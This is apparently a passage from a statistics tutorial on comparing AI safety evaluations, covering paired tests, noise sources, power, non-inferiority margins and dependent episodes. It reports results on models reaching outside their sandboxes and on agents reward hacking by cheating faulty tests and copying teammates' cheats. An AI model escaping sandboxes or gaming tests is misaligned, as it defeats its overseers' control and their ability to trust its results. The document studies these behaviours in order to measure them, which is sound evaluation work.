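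When failures are rare, even a large test set can yield too few discordant pairs to establish a difference. Five discordant pairs that all go against the same system give an exact p-value of 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, so the exact test needs at least six to reach significance at the 0.05 level. If two systems disagree on only five of 5,000 items, the difference cannot be significant at that level, however the five split. Similarly, an agent with no failures in the 60 routine episodes would look better than A, which had two, but the p-value would be 0.5.

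### Noise from the items and noise from reruns

A single run through each episode mixes the two kinds of luck that Miller separates: *item noise*, from the choice of items, and *rerun noise*, from the system's varying answers to the same item. With *K* runs per item, the variance of the mean loss difference is

(item variance + rerun variance / *K*) / *n*.

If half of the variance of 0.15 for agents A and B came from each source, running every episode ten times would reduce the standard error of the difference from 3.5 to 2.6 points. No number of reruns would bring it below 2.5 points, the standard error from a single run of 240 episodes.

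How much reruns help depends on the relative size of the two terms, which Wang (2025) measures in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang computes the variance of the paired difference for every pair of models that answered the same questions. Where there are several answers per question, Wang splits this variance into an item part and a rerun part, called data noise and prediction noise in the paper. The analysis covers more than 100,000 pairs of models.

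The first of its two main findings is that the total noise is predictable. On most tests, a paired difference between models of similar accuracy *p* has a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*), so its standard error is about the same as that of one model's score. Wang explains this with a simple model in which both systems have the same chance *u* of answering a question correctly, and *u* varies between questions according to a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution. Most questions are then either easy for both systems or hard for both. The variance of the difference on one question is 2*u*(1 − *u*), which averages to *p*(1 − *p*) over all questions.

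This rule predicts a variance of 0.09 for agents A and B, but theirs is 0.15 because their chances of failure differ from one episode to the next. A variance well above the rule's prediction may suggest that each system has its own weaknesses, although 18 discordant pairs would be only weak evidence of this.

The second finding is that rerun noise is usually larger than item noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the rerun part. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per problem, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant. After averaging the results over five successive stages of training, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

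Wang's example with HumanEval shows the combined gain for two models that solve about half of the problems.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

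Pairing and averaging help much more together than separately, because pairing removes most of the item noise and averaging removes the rerun noise. The last column gives the smallest *observed* gap that would count as a difference. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would be smaller about half the time, so detecting a difference reliably requires a larger true gap or more items (see the next section).

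Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and safety tests may not behave the same way. A model that has learned to refuse a certain kind of request may refuse it every time. Nearly all the noise then comes from the choice of items, and rerunning the test helps little. Results vary more from run to run for agents that take many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single pass through the test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Many papers report improvements of two or three points as progress, but a difference that small may be only run-to-run variation.

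Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, changes the system under test and may not remove rerun noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still found a standard deviation above 1.5 points at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can also turn rerun noise into item noise. Miller shows this with a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, the item variance is 1/12 and the rerun variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the rerun variance disappears but the item variance triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging reruns can no longer reduce any of it. Wang observed much the same on a test of code reasoning, where item noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and rerun noise at 0.8, with similar totals.

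Counting reruns as if they were new items overstates the precision of a result. Suppose agent A failed the same 12 episodes every time. Running the test ten times would give 120 failures in 1,200 attempts, and an evaluator who treated these attempts as independent items would report a standard error of 0.9 points. But the evaluator would know no more about other episodes than after the first run, when the standard error was 2.7 points. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each item, then computing the standard error from the item averages.

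If an agent completes ten runs of each of 60 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on its average failure rate on those 60 episodes is 0.5%. If the agent behaves the same way on every rerun, the bound for new episodes of the same kind is still 4.9%. Keller and colleagues make the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is measured on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which extends to new ones. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes item noise that does not matter when the questions are fixed. Keller and colleagues can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy with a statistical model of question difficulty, but this requires more assumptions.

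### Differences caused by computing resources

Some errors push every item in the same direction, and neither kind of noise includes them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) gives an example. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with six settings for the limits on memory and processing power. The harness and tasks stayed the same. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones (p < 0.01).

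Part of the reason is that infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits, often because a program briefly exceeded its memory allowance, compared with 0.5% under no limits. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources reduced these errors but did not clearly raise the success rate, because the agent would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use new methods, such as installing large software libraries. Generous limits therefore favour agents that solve problems by brute force over agents that write lean code, and tight limits do the reverse.

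The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Confidence intervals don't account for differences in set-up. If system A ran on a larger machine than system B, a bigger test would only measure the combined effect of model and machine more precisely. Running both systems on the same machines, in random order, removes the most obvious form of the problem, but it doesn't determine which resource limit is right, and the ranking could depend on that limit.

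### Whether a few well-chosen items can replace many

The intervals above treat all items alike, but some distinguish between systems much better than others. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, uses this to shorten tests. Its common two-parameter form gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability when ability is close to the item's difficulty. In a safety test, "ability" is the tendency to give the response that the test rewards. An item provides *a*²P(1 − P) of information about θ, where P is the model's chance of passing. This is greatest when P is 50%. An item with the same discrimination that the model passes 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth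 as much information.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, fitted this model to the answers of 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers estimated the item parameters on three-quarters of the language models and used the rest to check how well a short test predicted the score on the full one. They compared the short test with random sets of items of the same size.

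Careful selection is most useful when an evaluator can run only a handful of items, for example to check a model every day during training. An *adaptive* test chooses each item based on the model's previous answers. With about ten items, it predicted the full scores on three of the benchmarks with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. At 25 items the advantage was 4 to 21%. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

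Even then, the error is large compared with the gaps evaluators usually care about. When models' scores for strictness in refusing requests were predicted from a fixed test of 25 items, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. If the errors for two models are independent, the error in the difference between them is about 0.066, or nearly seven points on a scale of 100. The ranking from the short test was still almost right, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the models differed widely, from small open ones to large commercial ones. It is much harder to tell a model from its immediate successor.

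Wang doubts the approach can work when rerun noise is large, because a few noisy answers are not a reliable signal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't settle this, since they collected only one answer per model and item, at temperature zero. Adaptive tests also give different items to different models, so an evaluator loses the benefit of pairing and cannot use McNemar's test.

A shortened test has another drawback when relative safety depends on context. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted, discrimination is always positive, so within a benchmark the model with higher ability is more likely to pass each item. Agents A and B violate this assumption, since A does better in routine episodes and B does better under time pressure. A single ability score would rate them as equal, and the reversal would be counted as noise. Items on which the usual ranking does not hold would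 also tend to get low discrimination, and the selection would drop them. The researchers had to remove items that all the existing models answered alike, so the shortened test would miss a new model that was the first to fail one of those items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, and that no single ability could summarise all eight benchmarks. They also tested a statistic that flags models whose pattern of passes and failures is improbable given their ability. When they told models to be especially cautious in only one category of harm, the statistic flagged 90% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But that test used 196 items, and a flag does not measure how safe the model is in that category.

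Comparing systems within a context requires enough test items from that context. A 25-item test spread over eight languages has about three items per language. If a system fails none of three items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that language is still 63%.

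## Finding no difference and showing that a system is no worse

If a developer wants to replace agent B with agent A, the agents' tie at 12 failures each doesn't show that A is just as safe, because the interval is about seven points either way.

People tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- *A is safer than B.* The whole 95% interval for the loss difference must lie below zero.
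- *The test detected no difference.* The interval only has to include zero.
- *A is no worse than B by more than a stated margin.* The upper end of the interval must lie below the margin.

A non-significant result supports only the claim that the test detected no difference. That may be because the test was too small, since a test with three items would detect no difference between almost any two systems. A large test can show both that A is worse than B and that the difference is smaller than the margin the evaluator had decided to accept. For example, the margin might be 2 points and the interval for the difference 0.5 to 1.5 points.

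Reports on AI systems often use wording that could mean any of these. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" in tests of its behavior. Readers can't check such a statement without knowing how large a difference would still count as comparable.

### How many items it takes to detect a difference

Suppose two systems have true failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, which differ by δ, and each runs on its own *n* independent items. The standard error of the observed difference is √(*V*/*n*), where

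*V* = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

The test reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around δ, and 80% of the time it is larger than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8√(*V*/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × *V* / δ².

If both systems run on the same items, *V* is the variance of the paired loss difference. For agents A and B it is 0.15, so detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time would take about 470 episodes. With 120 episodes, the smallest gap the test would detect that often is 9.9 points.

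Miller uses the same formula with separate terms for item noise and rerun noise. In one example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another, detecting a gap of 3 points requires 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000.

That is far too few for rare failures. Detecting that a new system has halved a small failure rate *p* takes about 47/*p* items per system, or 4,700 if the old rate was 1% and 47,000 if it was 0.1%. Before the test, the evaluator should set δ to the smallest gap that would matter. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap only restates the p-value.

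### The sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often several of its models used material from outside one. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios and that Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1% of them. The table compares Mythos 5.2 with three other models. The intervals assume 1,800 independent scenarios per model and ignore pairing, because the rates alone don't show which scenarios each model failed.

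| Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) compared with | Scenarios per model for 80% power | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (39%) | about 20 | −35.9 | −38.3 to −33.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (5.1%) | about 1,500 | −2.0 | −3.3 to −0.7 |
| Opus 5.5 (3.3%) | about 120,000 | −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.9 |

For Mythos 5 the formula gives 17 scenarios, but the bell-curve approximation is poor with so few, and an exact test needs about 20.

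Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model is less likely to escape. The difference from Mythos 5 is far too large to be luck, but the new model had about 56 failures to Opus 5.5's 59. If the true rates were exactly 3.1% and 3.3%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would wrongly find a difference between identical models.

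Pairing could reduce the number of scenarios needed, but probably not enough. In the most favourable case, where Opus 5.5 fails every scenario that Mythos 5.2 fails plus a few more, detecting the difference between the two models would still take about 4,000 scenarios. If their failures were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number at all.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. The newest models reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but Faisal reports that they misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6%. Telling 0.6% from 1.6% takes about 1,700 independent scenarios per model, which is close to the number Siren has. But the scenarios share 26 sandbox environments, so they are unlikely to be fully independent,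 and the test probably has less power than it would with that many independent scenarios.

### Testing for non-inferiority and equivalence

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that the systems are equal and looks for evidence against it. A *non-inferiority test* starts from the hypothesis that A is worse than B by at least a margin *M*, and the evaluator has to find evidence against that. A passes if

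observed difference + 1.645 × standard error < *M*.

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the bound is one-sided. For agents A and B, the difference is 0 and the standard error is 3.5 points, so the upper bound is 5.8 points. This exceeds a margin of 5 points, so the result does not show that A is no worse than B. A would pass with a margin of 6 points, but choosing that margin after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of the test.

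The sandbox results look more useful for showing that a system is no worse. The upper bound on how much worse Mythos 5.2 is than Opus 5.5 is 0.8 points. The test cannot establish which of the two is safer, but it would support the claim that Mythos 5.2 is at most one point worse if Anthropic had fixed that margin beforehand.

An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference between A and B is smaller than *M* in both directions. The usual method is *two one-sided tests*. One tests the hypothesis that A is worse by *M* or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that A is better by *M* or more. A and B count as equivalent only if both hypotheses are rejected. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*M* and *M*. Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 10%, because the true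 difference cannot be beyond both limits at once.

Non-inferiority is usually enough for a release decision, since few people would object to a safer model. Equivalence is more useful when any change would be a problem, for example when a developer wants to show that a cheaper way of running a model doesn't change its answers.

These tests also need many episodes. If A and B were equally safe, showing with 80% power that A is at most 5 points worse would take about 370 episodes, and showing that the two are equivalent within 5 points would take about 510. Halving the margin would quadruple both figures.

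### Choosing the margin

No statistical method can supply the margin, because the margin is the amount of extra harm considered acceptable. Multiplying the margin by expected use can make the choice concrete. If people will run an agent 200,000 times a month, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 1,000 additional unsafe acts a month. That may be tolerable if the unsafe act is sending a draft too early, but not if it is deleting a customer's records. Setting a separate margin for each level of severity therefore makes more sense than using one margin for all failures.

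The margin also has to suit the baseline rate. Adding one point to a 3.3% failure rate increases it by about a third, whereas adding one point to a 0.1% rate makes failures eleven times as common. For rare harms, evaluators may prefer a ratio, such as "no more than 1.5 times the old rate". Under a ratio margin, the amount of evidence depends on the number of failures. If two systems are equally safe, evaluators need about 75 failures from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one's rate is less than 1.5 times the old one's. That means about 2,300 items per system at a failure rate of 3.3% and 75,000 at 0.1%. For Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the upper bound on the ratio is about 1.27.

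A ratio can also mislead. An increase from one failure in ten million to two doubles the rate but may add less harm than a 5% rise in a common failure. Reporting the bound as both a ratio and an absolute difference requires no extra testing.

In drug trials, regulators often base the margin on the old drug's proven advantage over a placebo, for example by requiring the new drug to keep at least half of that advantage. This rule works badly for AI systems because the baseline system may be very unsafe. Suppose an evaluator treated Mythos 5, which escaped in 39% of scenarios, as the placebo and Opus 5.5, which escaped in 3.3%, as the old drug. The margin would be half the difference, or nearly 18 points, so a model that escaped in a fifth of scenarios could still count as no worse than Opus 5.5.

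The comparison system matters as much as the margin. Nearly any model would be no worse than Mythos 5 in this test. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one, small losses can add up. With a one-point margin, five releases could raise the failure rate by almost five points without any of them exceeding the margin. Comparing every release with one fixed reference prevents this.

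Developers benefit from a generous margin, so customers, an outside evaluator or a regulator should arguably set it. At a minimum, the developer should publish it before the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's tests of biological risk. The scores rose but stayed below the threshold for stricter treatment, and Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed it.

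### Whether small tests reward vagueness

If "we found no significant increase in harm" is enough for release, a developer does better with a weak test than a strong one. Suppose the old model fails 5% of the time and the new one 10%. With 50 items per model, an ordinary significance test misses the difference 84% of the time. A developer who uses 1,500 items will almost certainly find it, and will have to delay the release or explain the result.

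A non-inferiority test reverses this incentive, because the claimant has to supply the evidence and a wide interval counts against the new model. The table uses the same failure rates and a margin of 2 points. The last column shows how often a new model exactly as safe as the old one would pass.

| Items per model | New model twice as unsafe: ordinary test finds nothing | New model twice as unsafe: passes non-inferiority test | New model equally safe: passes non-inferiority test |
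|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 1% | 12% |
| 500 | 15% | under 0.1% | 42% |
| 1,500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 81% |

A developer with a safe model now has a reason to run a large test. But small developers, and anyone who tests long agent runs, will often be unable to show that a good system is no worse. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. For a minor fault, banning release until somebody has run 1,500 episodes would be excessive, and reporting the upper bound may be enough. When the harm could be catastrophic, it is reasonable to count uncertainty against the system. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5.1, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low because its uncertainty had increased.

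The burden of proof doesn't protect against measurement errors that hide differences, however. Judge errors shrink the observed gap, as described earlier. If the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a true increase of 7 points appears as about 4.6 points, and a large enough test would wrongly show that the new system is within a 5-point margin. Careless measurement makes it harder for a developer to show an improvement, but it can help a system pass a non-inferiority test. Evaluators therefore need some evidence that their test would have detected harm if there had been any.

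### A test for changes in a model's disposition

The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan provides such evidence in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), a study of whether further training changes a model's tendencies. Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The main test measured whether each version would decline chances to expand its own resources or access, using 30 questions in six paraphrases each. Kaplan compared versions on the same paraphrases and computed intervals by resampling whole questions, because answers to paraphrases of one question are related.

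Every version also answered everything twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference in this *null test* is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. This happened for 2 of 40 intervals on the main test, 1 of 40 on the test of accepting human oversight, and none of 40 on the test of refusing harmful requests. The training on wholly harmful advice reduced Qwen's share of acceptable answers on the main test by 12 points, so the test could detect a change that Kaplan had good reason to expect.

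Qwen was trained on a set of answers, three-quarters of them harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its rate of unacceptable answers was 1.2 points higher than that of the version trained only on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from 0.9 points lower to 2.9 points higher, so the two versions were equivalent within 3 points. This equivalence did not hold with reasoning switched off, when the same model's rate was 30 points higher.

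A non-significant difference is weak evidence of safety. With reasoning off, a version trained on one-quarter harmful advice gave unacceptable answers 4.7 points more often, with a 90% interval from 0.3 points less to 9.2 points more. The difference was not significant, but the interval was too wide to show equivalence within 5 points. At higher shares of harmful advice, the increase was 15 points and then 30, so the 4.7-point increase was probably the start of a real change.

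Kaplan used 5 points as a reference for "no effect" when planning the experiments, but did not set it as a formal bound before measuring. An earlier Kaplan study of cheaper ways to run models set its bounds in advance. The omission is a limited problem because Kaplan reports the smallest bound that each interval supports, so readers can apply their own margin.

The 3-point bound looks too tight for two other reasons. The versions with reasoning on ran on different servers, and the interval leaves out variation between servers, which was up to about 3 points for the unmodified model. Kaplan also discarded replies in which the model ran out of space before answering, and asked again. A later experiment cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. In that experiment, the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice gave unacceptable answers 4.4 points more often than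 the version trained on correct advice, and this time the difference was significant.

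## Dependent losses and the Diebold–Mariano test

Most of the calculations so far assume that items are independent, meaning that knowing the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Evaluations of agents often break this assumption. If agents A and B did their 120 office tasks in one long session, or if the tasks were ten versions each of 12 scenarios, the results would probably be less informative than those from 120 independent episodes. The usual standard error would then be too small, and the test would raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

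### Where the dependence comes from

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, so a chatbot that has already explained half of a harmful procedure will probably explain the rest. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another in the same way. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may act on the mistake until step 20, and a grader who scores every step will then count one error many times.

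Evaluators also create dependence when they write a few scenarios and generate many variants of each. If agent A tends to forward attachments without checking them, it is likely to fail most variants of a scenario about attachments.

Memory can carry a failure from one task to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so doing so was cheating. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat while working on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rates were 39% if the previous agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had seen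 no teammate's work. A fresh start therefore seems to remove most of the dependence, but perhaps not all of it. With 168 agents per condition, the 95% interval for the remaining difference runs from about −3 to 17 points.

Agents that can see one another's work may copy it. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

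The network experiment's 9,167 observations come from 2,292 agents counted once in each of four rounds, and the agents belong to only 12 networks. The Wilson intervals in Vaid's figures treat agents as independent, so they are too narrow for agents grouped in networks. Vaid also compared two network layouts, in which 34% and 26% of agents cheated, and acknowledges that the design had little power to detect a difference between them. The experiment used two problems, and none of the 3,055 observations on the second was a cheat, so it gives little idea of how often cheating would spread on a third.

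Dependence can also differ between systems. In a separate experiment by Vaid, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The main model in the study, gpt-5.6-luna, usually copied such cheats.

Statisticians distinguish *serial dependence*, in which observations are related through their order, from *clustering*, in which observations in the same group resemble one another. Turns in a conversation can be serially dependent, since turn 7 may resemble turn 6 more than turn 1. Ten variants of a scenario are clustered, because they resemble one another whatever order they are run in. A set of many conversations has both kinds, because the turns have an order and each conversation is a group.

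### How much information dependent episodes hold

Let *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ be the loss differences and *d̄* their mean. The variance of the mean adds up the covariances of every pair of differences, including each difference with itself:

Var(*d̄*) = (1/*n*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ).

If the episodes are independent, only the *n* terms with *i* = *j* remain. Each equals the ordinary variance γ₀, so the variance of the mean is γ₀/*n*, and its square root is the usual standard error.

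For a series with an order, let γₗ be the covariance between differences that are *l* places apart. There are *n* − *l* such pairs, and the double sum counts each of them twice, so

Var(*d̄*) = (1/*n*) × [γ₀ + 2 Σₗ (1 − *l*/*n*) γₗ].

In a long series, 1 − *l*/*n* is close to 1 at the lags *l* where the covariance is large enough to matter. The expression in brackets is then approximately γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), which is the *long-run variance*.

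Suppose the correlation between neighbouring differences is ρ, and that it falls to ρ² two places apart, ρ³ three places apart, and so on. This pattern is called first-order autocorrelation. The long-run variance is then γ₀ multiplied by

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so 120 episodes have an *effective sample size* of 40, meaning their mean is as precise as the mean of 40 independent episodes.

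The calculation for groups is simpler. If each group has *m* items, any two items in a group have correlation ρ, and different groups are unrelated, then every item has *m* − 1 correlated partners. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For 12 scenario families of ten variants each with ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 120 episodes are equivalent to about 32 independent ones.

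| 120 episodes of agents A and B | Variance grows by | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 120 | ±6.9 points |
| In order, autocorrelation 0.5 | 3 | 40 | ±12.0 points |
| 12 families of ten, correlation 0.3 | 3.7 | 32 | ±13.3 points |

Generating more variants doesn't help much. With 100 variants per family, the evaluator would run 1,200 episodes and have an effective sample size of 39, and no number of variants could raise it above 12/0.3 = 40. Spreading the original 120 episodes over 24 families of five would raise the effective sample size to 55, although somebody would have to write 12 more scenarios.

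Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. Anthropic's Siren test has about 69 scenarios per sandbox environment. A correlation of only 0.02 between scenarios in the same environment would reduce the effective sample size from about 1,800 to about 760.

Dependence also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If an agent completes 120 independent episodes without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 2.5%. If the episodes were instead 12 families of ten variants, and all variants in a family always had the same outcome, the evaluator would have only 12 independent observations, and the bound would be 22%.

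The correlation in these formulas is between loss *differences*, and it may be smaller than the correlation between one system's losses. If a scenario is equally hard for both systems, its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. But if A handles a scenario badly and B handles it well, B does better on every variant and the differences are strongly correlated. Evaluators should therefore estimate the correlation from the differences. It can be negative, in which case the usual standard error is too large.

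### The test step by step

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, designed their test for a wide range of losses, including ones that punish errors in one direction more heavily. It also allows each forecaster's errors to be correlated over time and the two forecasters' errors to be correlated with each other. In the form set out by Coroneo and Iacone, it has five steps:

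1. For each period *t* from 1 to *T*, subtract B's loss from A's to get *d*ₜ.
2. Average the differences to get *d̄*.
3. Estimate the long-run variance from the covariances in the data, with weights that decline to zero at a chosen cut-off *M*: σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σₗ (1 − *l*/*M*) γ̂ₗ, for *l* from 1 to *M* − 1.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error: DM = *d̄* / (σ̂/√*T*).
5. If the systems have the same expected loss, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in long series. Report a difference at the 5% level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

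The test differs from an ordinary paired test only in the variance in step 3, but that can change whether a difference is significant. In the 1,000-item example from the first section, A's failure rate was two percentage points lower than B's, a gap of 2.24 standard errors. If those items were successive turns with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the statistic would be 2.24/√3 = 1.29, and the p-value would rise from 0.025 to about 0.20. Agents A and B in the office example tie, so their statistic is zero whatever the variance.

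Forecasting theory offers some guidance on choosing the cut-off. Inflation forecasts made in January for June and in February for July will both miss a shock in April, so their errors are correlated. If forecasts made *h* months ahead are the best possible under squared error, their errors are correlated only up to *h* − 1 months apart, and Diebold and Mariano stopped the sum there. They gave the included covariances equal weight, which can produce a negative variance estimate. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens often when forecasters look several periods ahead and the sample is small. The declining weights in step 3 prevent negative estimates.

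No such theory predicts how long an AI agent's mistakes should persist, so evaluators often rely on their software's default. In the Python library statsmodels, the default number of lags is at least the cube root of the number of observations, rounded up, which is five for 120 episodes. If the true autocorrelation were 0.5, using five lags would give an estimated variance growth factor of 2.3 instead of 3, even if every covariance were known exactly, and the false-alarm rate would be about 8%. Estimating the covariances from only 120 episodes adds more error, so short series need the corrections in the next section.

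### When the assumptions fail

The test assumes that the loss differences are *stationary*, meaning that their mean, variance and covariances stay the same over time. A long agent run may not meet this condition, because text accumulates as the run proceeds and one serious mistake can change everything that follows. The developer of a hosted system may also update it during the evaluation.

The order in which the evaluator runs the episodes can create a similar problem. Suppose the evaluator of A and B ran the 60 routine episodes first and then the 60 time-pressured ones, and no episode influenced another. The expected loss difference would jump from −0.12 to +0.12 when the context changed. Neighbouring episodes would tend to have similar loss differences because they shared a context, and the standard error estimated with five lags would be about 4.2 points. If the two kinds of episode alternated,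 it would be about 3.4 points. The evaluator could therefore change the result by changing an arbitrary order, so the test should be used only when the order of the losses is meaningful.

The test also assumes *weak dependence*, meaning that correlations fade quickly enough for the long-run variance to be finite. How quickly they need to fade depends on the length of the series. With an autocorrelation of 0.95, 120 episodes hold about as much information as three or four independent ones, but 100,000 episodes would still hold plenty of information. Coroneo and Iacone show that as dependence grows, the test first loses power. Beyond a certain point, it cannot distinguish equal forecasters from unequal ones and often reports differences that don't exist.

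Strong dependence often comes from a poor competitor. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant prediction of 2%. The constant was less accurate over short horizons, but it stayed wrong in the same direction for long periods, which made the loss differences highly dependent. The test did not detect that the constant was worse. It may therefore be harder to show that a good forecast beats a bad one than that it beats one nearly as good. Something similar could happen with AI agents if the baseline is a weak agent stuck repeating the same failed action. Coroneo and Iacone suggest checking first for a *unit root*, the extreme case in which the effect of a shock never fades.

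### Forecasts, models and deployed systems

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects that economists often use the test to compare models, when it was intended to compare forecasts. They do this by pretending to forecast periods whose outcomes are already known. Diebold argues that full-sample methods are a simpler and more convincing way to compare models.

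The same distinction applies to AI. If agent A commits fewer unsafe acts than agent B, the reason may be its prompt, its safeguards or its limited access to files. The test doesn't establish that A's underlying model is safer, or that A would still be safer with a different prompt. This hardly matters to a customer choosing between two finished products, who will use the whole system. A developer deciding which model to build on would need to run both with the same prompt, tools and safeguards, and even then the result might depend on which ones the developer chose.

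### Clustered standard errors

If the items come in groups, the evaluator can allow for dependence without modelling it. The method is to add up the deviations from the mean within each group, square each total, and sum the squares. For paired differences, Miller gives a formula equivalent to

standard error = (1/*n*) × √[Σ_c *S*_c²],

where *S*_c is the sum of *d* − *d̄* over the items in group *c*. Deviations in the same direction reinforce each other before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. The pattern of correlation within a group can take any form, but different groups must be independent.

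Suppose the 120 episodes of A and B came from 12 families of ten variants. In three families, A alone failed on three variants, and in another three, B alone failed on three. The remaining six families had no discordant pairs. The family totals of A's failures minus B's are then +3 three times, −3 three times and 0 six times. This gives a standard error of √54/120, or 6.1 points, compared with 3.5 points if the episodes were independent.

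The method needs a reasonable number of groups. If nine families each had one episode that only A failed and one that only B failed, every total would be zero, and so would the standard error. A standard error of zero would imply that the difference is known exactly, which 12 families cannot establish.

The adjustment can be large on real tests. Miller computed the usual and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each mathematics problem in several languages. With ten versions of each problem, the MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 assumed for the scenario families. These ratios are for single models' scores, and the ratio for a difference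 between two models could be higher or lower.

### Resampling whole families

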